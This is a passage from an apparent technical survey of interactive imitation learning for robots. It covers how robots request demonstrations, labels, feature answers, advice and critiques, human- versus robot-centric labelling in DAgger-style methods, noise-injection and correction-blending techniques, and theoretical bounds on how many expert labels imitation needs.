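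*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) covers both diffusion policies and vision-language-action models, and is also learner-initiated. The policy proposes several actions, and a separate vision-language model judges which of them suits the task. Conformal prediction calibrates that judgement, and the system then chooses one of three outputs:

- carry out an action
- ask the user a question in ordinary language, if the instruction could mean more than one thing
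- ask for the policy to be retrained, if none of the proposed actions would work.

The earlier rules treat every kind of uncertainty as a reason to hand over control, even when a short answer from the person would be enough. An answer can tell the robot which of two cups the person wants, but it won't help if the robot can't grasp either one.

In *Assistron* (2026), the user can step in at any time, and the robot hands over control when the estimated probability of physical interaction passes a threshold and the model predicts that the gripper will open or close. Being close to an object isn't enough, because the robot may pass it without touching it. When it hands over, the robot suspends its gripper action, the user completes the grasp or release with a joystick, and the robot resumes control. The trigger is based on the assumption that the robot lacks precision during contact, not on its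 uncertainty about a particular grasp, so the robot would ask for help even with a grasp it could have managed alone.

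## What a robot can ask for, and how people receive the questions

A person can help a robot without controlling it. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) compared requests for a demonstration, for a judgment of the robot's own attempt, and for information about which aspects of the task matter. Other researchers have added advice for groups of states and comments on parts of a trajectory.

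### Asking about a jug of water

Suppose a robot has seen two demonstrations of pouring water from a jug into a glass. It could ask for any of the following.

| Request | Example | What the learner can infer | Work for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | "Which way should I move the jug now?" | The best action in one state | Specify one small movement out of context |
| Demonstration | "Show me how to pour, starting from up here." | A good action in every state along the way | Do the whole task |
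| Label | The robot pours. "Was that right?" | If yes, the same as from a demonstration; if no, only that something was wrong | Watch and answer yes or no |
| Feature | "Does the height of the jug matter?" | Whether a whole class of pours is acceptable | Think about the task in general, then answer briefly |
| Advice | "What should I do when the glass is nearly full?" | Which actions are better than others in many states | Name actions to prefer and avoid |
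| Critique | The robot pours. "Which parts were good and which were bad?" | Whether each action in the pour was good | Watch and mark a few points |

Most of the acquisition functions for choosing a state assume the robot will request an action there, which works well if the actions are few and have names. On a robot arm, the state might be the position and orientation of the hand, and an action a tiny change in both. Cakmak (2012), in *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots*, argues that people can't sensibly provide such an action, because these movements only mean something to them as part of a sequence.

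With a label request, the robot controls the whole trajectory, not just its starting point, but it may learn little from a "no". If the pour consists of eight movements, each right or wrong, "no" rules out just one of 256 possible patterns of mistakes. A critique identifies which movements were wrong, but not what the robot should have done instead. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest a compromise in which the robot performs the task in short pieces and asks after each whether it is right so far.

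The answer to one feature question can apply to many different pours. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the height of the jug matters or whether the side it approaches from matters, and the four possibilities are equally likely. If the person always pours at the usual height from the usual side, more demonstrations won't rule out any of them. The answer to "Does the height matter?" rules out two. Pouring from an unusual height and asking the person to label the pour also rules out two, but the robot may spill water.

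### The questions people ask

Cakmak and Thomaz expected people to find it easy to answer the kinds of question that people themselves ask. They had 12 people learn four tabletop tasks, abstract versions of making a sandwich, sorting laundry, adding salt, and scooping and pouring. For each task, participants watched two recorded demonstrations, asked the experimenter at least three questions and then tried the task. Each person asked roughly 41 questions in a session of about 25 minutes.

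Of these questions, 82% were about features, 14% asked for a label and 4% asked for a demonstration. The feature questions took four forms:

- whether something had to have a certain value, such as "The circle on the top, it has to be green?" (35%)
- whether something mattered at all (28%)
- whether a certain value was allowed (27%)
- what values were allowed (10%).

Most of the questions people asked (81%) called for a yes or no, and 62% involved handling or pointing at something. One participant, for example, lowered a block without tilting it while asking whether that was acceptable. People handled or pointed at things more often when learning a movement (74%) than when learning a goal (46%), presumably because movements are harder to describe in words. A robot can likewise turn its wrist while asking "Does this matter?" instead of describing the orientation of its hand about the x-axis.

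The study probably understates how useful demonstrations are to a learner. Participants could replay the recordings at any time, so they had less reason to ask for another demonstration. They also knew that their questions would serve as a model for robots.

### How people rated a robot's questions

In Cakmak and Thomaz's other experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon by moving its arm. They demonstrated each of three skills twice, then answered two scripted questions about it. For pouring cereal, Simon poured some and asked whether it could pour that way. For adding salt, it moved its hand to an unusual position and asked for a demonstration starting there. For pouring a soft drink, it asked whether the bottle had to start in a certain orientation and whether it could pour from different heights, moving its arm to show what it meant.

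| Request | Voted smartest | Voted easiest | Voted most informative | Seconds to ask | Seconds to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 3 | 10 | 4 | 14.1 | 3.3 |
| Demonstration | 2 | 3 | 8 | 7.4 | 24.1 |
| Feature | 13 | 5 | 6 | 9.6 | 7.2 |

The rankings for smartness differed significantly (p = 0.001). Those for ease (p = 0.21) and informativeness (p = 0.94) did not, so the study is only weak evidence that labels are easiest for people. Participants' comments suggest that they understood "informative" in different ways.

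Answers to feature questions took longer partly because several participants, none of them native English speakers, didn't understand what Simon was asking. Excluding these participants, the average response time was 4.1 seconds. Yes-or-no answers could leave out important conditions. One participant answered "yes" but explained in the questionnaire that this would work only with a full box of cereal. Some participants gave such details only on paper because they didn't trust the robot to understand them.

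Each kind of request always went with the same skill, so the votes may partly reflect those six particular questions. Simon also wasn't learning from the answers, so nobody could measure how much each request taught it. But a label can reveal good solutions that people wouldn't demonstrate. One of Simon's cereal pours was valid and came from a direction that none of the 18 people had demonstrated. Cakmak and Thomaz think the arm was hard to move there by hand.

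### How often to ask

An earlier paper, *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), tested who should decide when the robot asks a question. In the experiment, 24 people taught Simon simple concepts by arranging two paper shapes. For example, a "house" was a pink triangle on top of a square. Simon could ask the person to swap one of the shapes and say whether the result was still a house.

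Each arrangement had six properties: the colour, shape and size of both pieces. After one example of a house, each property might or might not matter, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 possible concepts. A good question halves that number, so Simon could find the right concept with six more answers. A teacher who knows the concept needs only five examples in total, compared with seven when Simon asks. After the first house, a second house that differs in all three irrelevant properties leaves 8 possibilities, and three near misses, each wrong in one relevant property, leave only one.

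In practice, most people taught far less efficiently. The figures below come from Cakmak's fuller account of the experiment, and the example counts are averages over the people who taught the exact concept.

| When Simon asked | Taught the exact concept | Examples needed | Who had control (1 = person, 7 = robot) | Enjoyment (out of 7) | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6/24 | 10.7 | 2.5 | 4.9 | – |
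| After every example | 24/24 | 8.3 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 79% |
| When the person's examples were no longer helping much | 23/24 | 8.4 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 69% |
| When the person invited a question | 20/24 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 66% |

Everyone taught without questions first, and the order of the other three conditions varied between participants. Some of the later improvement may therefore be due to practice, but practice alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 6 successful teachers to 20 or more.

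When people had to choose between the last two conditions, two thirds preferred to invite the questions themselves. Constant questions made teaching easy, but some participants found them annoying or felt that they were not needed as teachers, and one said it "turned my brain off". However, a robot that waits for an invitation may never get one, and four of the 24 people failed to teach the concept in that condition.

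In Cakmak's breakdown, people were about as willing to answer informative questions when Simon chose when to ask (87% answered) as when it asked after every example (84%). The overall rate in the last column is lower when Simon chose because 26% of its questions were then uninformative, compared with 7% when it asked after every example. Simon could request only one swap at a time, so it sometimes needed an uninformative intermediate step to reach a useful arrangement. People declined most of these requests. Cakmak and colleagues recommend avoiding them, since they may make people less willing to answer the useful ones.

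The questions saved little time. Sessions averaged about 20 steps in every condition, although when Simon asked questions it had usually learned the concept after eight or nine. It had no way to tell people it had finished. When it asked no questions, people overestimated its accuracy, putting it at 88% when it was 78%. A robot with a stopping rule, such as the threshold on possible loss that Brown and colleagues use, could announce when it has learned enough.

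### Advice for a group of states

Answering one question about every situation in which the glass is nearly full should take less effort than answering a separate question about each. Odom and Natarajan (2015), in *Active Advice Seeking for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a learner that requests advice where it is uncertain. Their longer paper with the same title (Odom and Natarajan, 2016) added the grouping of states. The algorithm is called ADVISE.

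1. Count how often the demonstrator took each action in each state.
2. Use k-means, a standard clustering method, to group states with similar proportions of actions.
3. Learn a reward from the demonstrations and work out the Boltzmann policy for it.
4. Score each state by U(s) = wF(s) + (1 − w)G(s), where F is the entropy of the demonstrator's actions, G is the entropy of the learner's policy and w is a weight between 0 and 1.
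5. Average the scores within each group, and ask about the group with the highest average. (The printed pseudocode adds the scores instead, which would favour large groups.)
6. Record which actions the expert prefers and which to avoid, learn a new reward and return to step 4.

For a nearly full glass, the expert might prefer "tilt back" and avoid "tilt further". The learner then requires, for every state s in the group,

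min over preferred a of Q(s,a) ≥ max over avoided a′ of Q(s,a′)

The learner finds the reward by linear programming, which optimises a weighted sum under a set of constraints. Contradicting a demonstration incurs a penalty, whereas the advice must always be satisfied. Good advice can therefore correct a bad demonstration, but the learner can't discount bad advice in the same way.

The 2015 version asked about individual states. Odom and Natarajan tested it in a small grid with obstacles, where the demonstrator acted at random in two important states. With ten pieces of advice, the learner reached the goal in 33.3% of games when it chose states by uncertainty and 9.9% when it chose them at random, compared with 0.8% without advice. With five pieces, choosing at random did better, at 9.7% against 6.1%.

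In the 2016 experiments, advice about groups of states led to better policies with fewer requests than advice about single states or randomly chosen ones. This held in a grid, a sailing task and a traffic-light task with 256 states. In another task, a drone had to visit waypoints in order after demonstrations that were wrong 40% of the time. Advice helped there too, but Odom and Natarajan compared it only with learning from the demonstrations without advice.

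The expert in these tests was a program that always gave correct advice. For a mixed group, it recommended the actions that were best in the most states. In the traffic task, only about 70% of states were in a group that mostly shared their best actions, so some of the advice must have been wrong for the others, but grouping still performed best. Performance fell when Odom and Natarajan deliberately moved states into the wrong groups in the grid and sailing tasks.

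These results show that one answer can usefully cover many states, but they don't show that a person could give it. ADVISE groups states by what the demonstrator did, and the groups may be hard to describe. For example, someone pouring water holds the jug still both while waiting for the glass and while the water is flowing well. The same answer suits both situations, but there is no simple way to ask about them together. The score can also miss a mistake that the demonstrator makes consistently. If the demonstrator always overfills the glass, the actions have little entropy, and the learner may confidently copy the mistake without ever asking.

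### Marking the good and bad parts

A person may be able to recognise a bad pour without knowing how to operate the robot. Cui and Niekum give the example of a robot that makes an error and contacts a remote call centre. Their method, Active Reward learning from Critiques (ARC), shows the person a trajectory, and the person divides it into good and bad segments. The learner uses an action's probability under the Boltzmann formula as the probability that the person will label it good, and otherwise expects the label "bad". This describes labelling poorly when two actions are equally good and clearly better than the rest, because each gets a probability of about ½ of being labelled good, although a careful person would approve of both.

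To choose a trajectory, the learner

1. samples rewards from its posterior and generates trajectories from the best policy for each
2. estimates how much information a "good" or "bad" label on the first action would give, weighting the two by their probabilities
3. assumes the expected label and moves on to the next action, continuing to the end
4. adds up the estimates, giving each action 0.9 times the weight of the one before, because later estimates depend on more assumed labels
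5. shows the person the trajectory with the highest total.

Every candidate trajectory in ARC comes from a policy with a single consistent aim. A trajectory built one informative action at a time could make a jug wobble back and forth, which would be hard to judge. The precaution is sensible because, according to *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), the questions a robot generates to optimise its own learning often mislead or confuse people.

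Cui and Niekum compared ARC with the 2009 entropy method in 100 random 8×8 grids with 48 features. In each round, ARC showed one trajectory of up to eight steps, while the entropy method asked for the best action in eight separate states. The entropy method learned faster per round at first, and ARC slowly caught up. This is expected, because learning that one of four possible actions is bad still leaves three. But the expert made only about two cuts per trajectory, and when Cui and Niekum counted a cut and an action as equal amounts of work, ARC did better.

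This advantage depends on that exchange rate. If each cut were as much work as naming four actions, the requests would take equal effort at two cuts per trajectory, and the entropy method would be ahead early on. Cutting might well take longer, because the person has to watch the whole trajectory and find where it goes wrong, but the trajectory also provides context that an isolated state lacks. The expert in these experiments was a program with access to the optimal policy, so the experiments can't show how much work a critique is for people.

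In a simulated task of placing an object on a table, ARC beat the entropy method after five rounds even without adjusting for effort. Cui and Niekum attribute this mainly to the small size of the task. One version also had several equally good actions in some states. ARC could learn that all of them were good, but the entropy method couldn't collect them all.

### Choosing the form of the question

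A robot can make different kinds of request as it learns. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol et al., 2022) presents an algorithm that chooses both the form and the content of each question. The forms include demonstrations, corrections and preferences, in which the person picks the better of two trajectories. Fitzgerald and colleagues describe it as the first algorithm to compare several forms by their expected information gain, which lets the robot compare the value of a demonstration directly with that of a one-word reply.

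The best form of request can change as the robot learns. If only one in a hundred of its pours is right, asking for a label provides at most 0.08 bits of information, because the answer is almost certain to be "no". A demonstration is likely to teach it much more. Once about half its attempts succeed, a label can provide up to 1 bit and takes very little effort to give.

INQUIRE also lets a designer set a cost for each form of request, which can change what the robot asks for. Suppose the robot ranks requests by information per second, using the times that Cakmak and Thomaz measured, and expects 3 bits from a demonstration and 1 bit from a label.

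| Time counted | Demonstration, bits per second | Label, bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Person's answer only | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Question and answer | 0.10 | 0.06 |

A robot that counts only the time a person spends answering would ask for a label. If it also counts the time the person spends watching it pour before answering, it would ask for a demonstration.

Fitzgerald and colleagues report that their method performs more robustly across tasks than earlier methods. But to compare kinds of question, a robot needs a model of how people answer each one, and it will overrate any kind that people find more confusing than the model assumes.

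*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) tries to make one of these models more realistic. The usual model of preferences assumes that people choose according to the total reward of each trajectory, and ignores what they are paying attention to. The new model gives each feature a weight for each question, which controls how much that feature influences the answer. The robot sets these weights before asking, based on the features it will ask the person to consider. If it asks someone to compare two pours only for spillage, the answer should change its beliefs about spillage but not about speed. This works only if people follow the instruction. If someone chooses a pour because it is faster, the robot will draw the wrong conclusion about how much they mind a spill.

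## Why people label learner-chosen states poorly

DAgger works only if the expert can give the right action in whatever state the learner reaches, which a planning program can do but a person often can't. Laskey and colleagues compared two ways of collecting labels from people. In human-centric sampling, which behaviour cloning normally uses, the person operates the robot through the whole task, and the learner records the command they gave in each state. In robot-centric sampling, which DAgger uses, the robot follows its current policy, and the person afterwards labels each state with the action the robot should have taken.

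### How a label goes wrong

People who label a robot's states can't see what each command does and adjust it, as they could while driving, because the robot never carries out the suggested action. In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) report this problem with the forest drone that Bagnell describes. The pilot moved a joystick to show what the drone should do while the drone followed its own policy. The pilot could easily choose left or right but often commanded too sharp a turn. The team warns that a policy can deteriorate quickly if it learns to copy such turns.

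Without feedback, the person labeling a state has to predict the dynamics. Someone driving a robot arm to push blocks apart can push a little, watch how the blocks slide and push again, but someone labeling a recording has to imagine how the blocks would slide. *Interactive Imitation Learning in State-Space* (2020) points out that some actions, such as joint torques, are also unintuitive to specify.

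Labelling live also adds a delay, because the pilot needs time to react if the drone suddenly turns towards a tree. At 1.5 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.3 seconds means the learner pairs the pilot's response to one image with an image taken 45 cm further on.

The learner's errors lead to states that the person has never been in, and some of these are hard to recover from. Laskey and colleagues taught a robot arm to separate one block from a cluster. When people drove the arm themselves, they moved it forwards and from side to side, but after the robot had made mistakes, the right action was sometimes to back up or change direction rapidly. Such manoeuvres are hard for a person to specify and for the learner to copy.

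### The comparison with perfect labels

Laskey and colleagues first compared the two methods in 100 random gridworlds where a program, rather than a person, supplied the right action. Each 15×15 grid had one goal cell with a reward of 10 and penalty cells with a reward of −10. The learner had 30 moves, and 16% of moves went to the wrong neighbouring cell.

- With a linear classifier as the policy, robot-centric sampling did better, although neither method matched the expert.
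- With decision trees of depth 100, both methods matched the expert and needed about the same amount of data.
- With the same trees and a 30% chance of a random label, both methods needed more data but still learned at similar rates.

Laskey and colleagues conclude that robot-centric sampling loses its advantage once the policy is flexible enough to represent the expert's behaviour and has enough data. However, the results on these grids may make human-centric sampling look better than it is. Random slips knocked the expert off course about five times in a 30-move demonstration, so its demonstrations already contained many recoveries.

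*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) reports a large advantage for the learner's own states. A program again supplied the labels. The table gives the share of retrievals that succeeded.

| Number of labels | Expert's states only | Learner's states included |
|---|---|---|
| 26,373 | 66.7% | 87.8% |
| 111,555 | 78.8% | 90.7% |

Training on the expert's states alone did worse than training on a dataset that had a quarter as many labels but included the learner's states. The states a learner reaches can therefore be well worth labelling if the labels are right.

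### Ten people and a cluster of blocks

The test with people used the block-separating task. A camera looked down on four blocks, and the robot succeeded if the centre of one block ended up at least 10 cm from the others. The robot could rotate its base and extend its arm. Its policy was a deep neural network.

Ten students took part, all familiar with robotics but not with the learning algorithms. Each drove the robot through 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more demonstrations by driving and labelled 40 of the robot's own attempts, in an order that varied between participants. To label an attempt, they watched a half-speed video and indicated the right movement with a mouse, while an overlay showed the size of that movement.

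Each method therefore had 60 trajectories per person, and the researchers tested every policy on 30 new arrangements. They also measured how well the policies predicted labels held back from training.

| | Human-centric | Robot-centric |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 40% |
| Error in arm extension | 2.1 ± 0.2 mm | 3.4 ± 1.0 mm |
| Error in rotation | 0.009 ± 0.001 rad | 0.014 ± 0.003 rad |

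Laskey and colleagues describe all three differences as statistically significant, but the last two, in prediction error, look weaker. The ranges are standard errors, and if the two groups are independent, these differences are only 1.3 and 1.6 standard errors. Higher error on held-out labels could also result from either inconsistent labels or states that were harder to learn.

In a follow-up test, five of the participants drove the robot through five demonstrations each, then tried to reproduce their own commands with the labelling interface. The correlation between the two sets of commands was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for arm extension. The labels therefore accounted for 36% of the variation in the driven commands for rotation and only 5% for extension (the squares of the correlations).

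These states came from the participants' own driving, so unfamiliar states and difficult recoveries can't explain the mismatch. The remaining explanations are the lack of feedback, the mouse interface and ordinary variation in how people drive. Nobody measured how closely two drives by the same person agree, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

The pilot is decent evidence that labelling through this interface produced worse policies than driving did. It is much weaker evidence about robot-centric sampling in general, because it involved ten people, one task and two rounds of labelling. A better interface might have changed the result.

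### Stuck on the wrong side

Laskey and colleagues also prove that robot-centric sampling can fail even with unlimited data and correct labels. In their example, a trip has three moves, each L or R, and the learner can choose between only two policies, always L or always R. At the start, the expert chooses L, which leads to the left half of the map with probability ¾ and to the right half with probability ¼. Choosing R always leads to the right half.

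| Half reached | Expert's labels | Mistakes by "always L" | Mistakes by "always R" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | L, L, L | 0 | 3 |
| Right | L, R, R | 2 | 1 |

"Always L" is a better policy than "always R". A learner that always chooses L reaches the right half on a quarter of its trips, so it averages half a mistake per trip, while one that always chooses R makes one mistake on every trip.

With human-centric sampling, the expert's trips average 2.5 L labels and 0.5 R labels. The learner picks the majority label, so with enough trips it settles on L.

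Robot-centric sampling can go wrong from the start. Suppose the learner begins with one demonstration, in which the expert slips to the right half. The labels are L, R, R, so the learner adopts "always R". Every trip it then makes leads to the right half, and the expert correctly labels it L, R, R again. R labels continue to outnumber L labels two to one, so the learner never changes its policy.

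This happens a quarter of the time with one initial demonstration and a sixteenth of the time with two. Each participant in the block task gave 20, which makes the chance that the learner begins with "always R" less than one in a million, so the example is unlikely to explain the pilot result.

The stuck learner also doesn't contradict DAgger's guarantee, which compares the learner with the best single policy on the states it has collected. In the right half, "always R" makes one mistake per trip and "always L" makes two. The learner has therefore chosen the best policy for its own data and has no regret in the online-learning sense. The term ε_N in the guarantee is ⅓ here, although "always L" has an error rate of only ⅙ in the states it would visit. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the learner will ever collect those states.

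Laskey and colleagues found a similar failure in a simulation where a learner had to push a point mass to a goal. In a region beyond the goal, the mass was four times as heavy and needed a different control rule. The expert's demonstrations stayed out of this region, and a linear policy trained on them matched the expert. Under robot-centric sampling, the learner entered the region, tried to fit one linear rule to labels from inside and outside it, and never matched the expert.

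Both failures depend on a policy that is too simple. A learner that could choose L at the start and R in the right half would fit every label in the first example. But robot-centric sampling did better in the gridworlds, where the linear policy was also too simple. With a limited policy, labels on recovery states help if the learner will keep reaching those states, but hurt if fitting them spoils a policy that would otherwise avoid those states.

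### What the drone's pilot needed

The drone team made robot-centric sampling work with a human expert. Their drone weighed 420 grams, saw through one camera and flew forwards at a fixed speed, while a linear controller chose how fast to move left or right. The team changed the labelling in three ways:

- A vertical line on the camera image moved with the joystick, showing the pilot roughly where the drone would go.
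- The pilot could label a recording afterwards, replayed three times slower than real time.
- The pilot could take over or force a landing to prevent a crash.

When a person takes over, the learner gets no labels in the most dangerous states. Ross and colleagues note that DAgger's guarantee still holds if the learner can find a policy that stays within the safe region.

After three rounds, they measured the average distance the drone flew before a failure.

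| | Park, one tree per 12×12 m | Forest, one tree per 3×3 m |
|---|---|---|
| Drone, all failures | 50 m | 40 m |
| Drone, ignoring foliage and obstacles outside the camera's view | 120 m | 120 m |
| Pilot, all failures | No failure in over 220 m | 80 m |

The drone flew about half as far as the pilot in the forest and less than a quarter as far in the park, a wider gap than Bagnell's summary suggests. Even so, it avoided more than 680 trees over 3.4 km of flight, and many of its failures involved things it couldn't see. In the forest, its performance fell slightly after the second round, then improved markedly after the third.

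These flights show that a person can label a learner's states well enough to train a useful policy. The team didn't test whether the same amount of ordinary piloting would have done worse. The paper reports that the moving line improved the pilot's labels but gives no measurements.

Laskey and colleagues gave their participants similar aids, but the labels still agreed poorly with how people drove. One possible reason for the difference is that the drone pilot had to give only a single number and could judge from the line where it would lead. The overlay in the block task showed the size of the movement but not how the blocks would slide.

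### Disturbing the driver

Another remedy, used in *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017), is to keep the person in control and add random noise to their commands during a demonstration. The robot drifts off course, the person steers it back, and the learner records the recovery. The person sees the effect of every command, and the robot stays fairly close to a good path.

The noise should resemble the mistakes the trained policy will make, but that policy doesn't exist yet. DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories) therefore estimates the noise in rounds.

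1. Collect some demonstrations and train a policy π̂ on them.
2. Compare the policy's action with the expert's in each demonstrated state.
3. Set the covariance of the noise, which determines its size and direction, from the average squared difference between the actions:

Σ̂ = (1/T) E[ Σ_t (π̂(s_t) − π_E(s_t))(π̂(s_t) − π_E(s_t))ᵀ ]

4. Multiply Σ̂ by a chosen factor, because the policy will probably make larger errors when it runs on its own.
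5. Collect more demonstrations with this noise, retrain on all the data and repeat if necessary.

Suppose the policy's errors are typically 2 cm sideways and 0.5 cm forwards. The noise is then four times as large sideways as forwards. Multiplying the covariance by 3 raises the typical disturbances to about 3.5 cm sideways and 0.9 cm forwards.

The theory behind this is weaker than the idea. Laskey and colleagues bound the gap between a policy's total error in the demonstrated states and in the states it reaches itself by T√(KL/2). T is the length of the task, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sets of trajectories differ. Without noise, KL is infinite if the policy ever takes an action that the expert never would. Their comparison with behaviour cloning proves only that any Gaussian noise makes KL finite. Since the gap can't exceed T, the bound gives no information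 unless KL is below 2.

The experiments are more persuasive. On four simulated walking and running robots, with a program as the expert, DART matched DAgger's performance, and on the most complex robot, a humanoid, it took a third of DAgger's computation time. DART's noise lowered the expert's reward by only 5% during data collection, while the policies DAgger ran to collect data earned over 80% less than the expert.

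Four people with robotics experience then taught a real robot to reach a mustard bottle behind other items in a cupboard. Each gave 10 ordinary demonstrations, followed by 30 more under each condition.

| Noise during the 30 later demonstrations | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (behaviour cloning) | 49% |
| 3 × estimated covariance | 79% |
| 6 × estimated covariance | 72% |

The sample of four people is very small, but the gain of 30 points is large. The difference between the two noise levels could easily be chance, so it is only weak evidence that the stronger noise made driving too hard. The study found that disturbed driving beat undisturbed driving, but it had no robot-centric condition, so it did not test whether disturbed driving also beats labelling afterwards.

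Estimating the noise may not be necessary. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) studies a simpler method that collects all its data at once. Half the demonstrations are undisturbed. In the other half, noise of a fixed size, equal in every direction, is added to the expert's actions. The learner always records the action the expert intended, not the disturbed one.

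The learner's error then provably grows at most in proportion to the length of the task, whereas with ordinary behavioral cloning of continuous actions, errors can grow exponentially. The proof requires smooth dynamics and policies, and an expert that recovers from small disturbances. In simulations with two running robots, this method did about as well as DAgger and DART.

The DART experiments found that equal noise in every direction led to unsafe policies. The size of the noise may explain the disagreement. DART's baseline used a standard deviation of 1 for every control, while Zhang and colleagues describe disturbances of about 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1, as sizeable for one of their robots. Their method also keeps some undisturbed demonstrations, so the learner doesn't see only paths that have drifted.

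All their experts were programs. They caution that equal noise in every direction may not suit very dexterous robots, and they do not establish how much repeated rounds of expert feedback would add.

A person's next action may also depend on a plan formed several steps earlier. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tested the method with a scripted expert that followed such plans, and success improved only with some settings. Noise in the recorded history can obscure what such an expert was trying to do.

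### Handing over the controls

Takeovers, as in HG-DAgger, also let the person see the effect of each correction, but they require switching control in the middle of a task. *RoboCopilot* (2025) explains that this is awkward with typical remote-control devices and has held back DAgger for complex two-armed robots. It introduces a control system designed for smooth takeovers.

Recent experiments suggest that such corrections are worth the effort. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), the operator takes over from a saved state shortly before a failure and demonstrates a full recovery. This led to higher success on four tasks than using only ordinary demonstrations, with the same total of 250 or 300 episodes in both cases.

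*Pixel-UMI* (2026) tested two rounds of corrections on folding a box and hanging up a jacket. The initial policy completed 6.8% of the task on average.

| Training data from the corrected runs | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person's interventions | 47.3% | 69.8% |
| The complete runs | 50.7% | 79.8% |

Replay can give the person time to prepare and still leave them in control. *VR-DAgger* (2026) lets the robot run alone in simulation and selects short segments where the robot's policy is uncertain. An operator then views these segments in virtual reality and corrects them. With 150 samples in total, training that included these corrections beat behaviour cloning by 6 to 14 percentage points on the hard versions of three tasks. Reviewing segments took about 40% less time per sample than supervising complete runs.

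In these comparisons, the operators control the robot during a correction instead of labelling its actions afterwards, so none of them repeats the comparison in the block study. The results support correcting the learner's mistakes, but they don't show that people have become better at labelling isolated states.

Full control doesn't guarantee good data either. In *BlenDAgger*, Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 14 people with little robot experience to correct policies for scooping almonds and putting a can in a cupboard. When the learner trained on the takeovers people made under HG-DAgger, its success rate at scooping fell to 0% in both rounds.

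BlenDAgger instead combines the person's command with the policy's:

executed action = (1 − α) × person's action + α × policy's action

The person gets more control (a lower α) when their action differs from the policy's, when the policy is in an unfamiliar state or when the person pushes harder on the controls. If the person commands a speed of 1.0 to the right and the policy proposes 0.2, the robot moves right at 0.6 when α is 0.5. The learner trains on this blended action.

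The novices' blended corrections improved the policy in both rounds of both tasks, and improved it more than their full takeovers did in three of the four cases. The novices also completed the tasks faster with blended corrections, but didn't report a lower workload. Changes of control were smoother, and the corrections stayed closer to the existing training data, which may explain part of the gain.

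Two of the researchers also supplied corrections over five rounds. With their data, the success rate for scooping reached 50% with blending and 15% with full takeovers. In the cupboard task, the rates reached 70% and 40%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the size of blending's advantage is uncertain.

Both methods gained less from the novices' data than from the researchers'. Skill may not be the only reason, because the researchers used a virtual-reality controller for these tasks and the novices used a desktop device.

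A learner can also allow for bad labels. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) replaces the single target action with a set of acceptable actions inferred from the person's corrections. If someone moves the robot's hand 10 cm to the left when 7 cm would have been best, the learner can treat the correction as evidence that it should go further left, without copying the exact distance. In simulations and on real robots, this method was competitive with the best alternatives when the labels were accurate and substantially more robust when they were noisy or incomplete.

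## How many expert labels imitation needs

Even if every expert label is correct, the learner needs enough of them. The quadratic formula for behaviour cloning gives how much a clone with a given error rate can lose over a task, but not how many demonstrations would reduce that error rate, or whether asking the expert questions would reduce it sooner. Since 2020, theorists have given answers that seem to contradict each other, mostly because they make different assumptions about the policy and count the expert's work in different units.

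### Limits with and without questions

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, studied tasks with |S| states and T steps, where each step pays between 0 and 1 and the right action in a state may differ from step to step. Call the gap between the expert's average total reward and the learner's the shortfall. After N demonstrations by a deterministic expert, the clone's average shortfall is at most of order

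|S|T² / N

If the learner runs N episodes itself and asks for the expert's action in every state it visits, its shortfall on the hardest tasks is still of order |S|T²/N. Some states remain unvisited whatever the learner does. In those states it has no data on what the expert would do or where the actions lead, so it has to guess, and on these tasks a wrong guess can ruin the rest of the episode.

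In this worst case, an exact simulator helps more than querying the expert. The 2020 paper's algorithm, MIMIC-MD, copies the expert wherever the demonstrations show what to do. Elsewhere, it picks actions that make its pattern of visits match the expert's as closely as possible. It makes no queries, and its shortfall is at most of order |S|T^(3/2)/N.

Asking the expert questions starts to help once mistakes are recoverable. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, assume that one wrong action loses at most u if the expert takes over immediately, the same u as in DAgger's guarantee. A learner that can ask then has a shortfall of order u|S|T/N, while a learner with only demonstrations can still have one of order |S|T²/N.

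The table applies these bounds to a task with 100 states and 100 steps, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| What the learner has | Worst-case shortfall | Episodes for a shortfall of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only, even if u = 1 | \|S\|T²/N | 1,000,000 |
| Queries, mistakes may be unrecoverable | \|S\|T²/N | 1,000,000 |
| Demonstrations and known dynamics | \|S\|T^(3/2)/N | 100,000 |
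| Queries, u = 1 | u\|S\|T/N | 10,000 |

### A ditch with and without a way out

Suppose a drive lasts 100 steps and each step on the road earns a reward of 1. A wrong turn puts the car in a ditch, where it earns nothing and has 100 possible actions. In one version of the task, exactly one of these actions returns the car to the road, and in the other, none does.

Two learners each take a wrong turn on 1% of their steps on the road. One is a clone, which has no example from the ditch because the expert never enters it, so there it repeats some action that is almost certainly wrong. The other has asked the expert once what to do in the ditch. The table shows the average number of steps each one loses.

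| | One way out (u = 1) | No way out (u = 99) |
|---|---|---|
| Clone that guesses wrong | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| Learner that has asked in the ditch | 1.0 | 36.6 |

One label saves more than 35 steps if there is a way out and saves none otherwise. Rajaraman and colleagues use the same construction in their proof, adding a bad state where only one of at least T actions leads to recovery. The expert never visits this state, so no number of demonstrations reveals that action.

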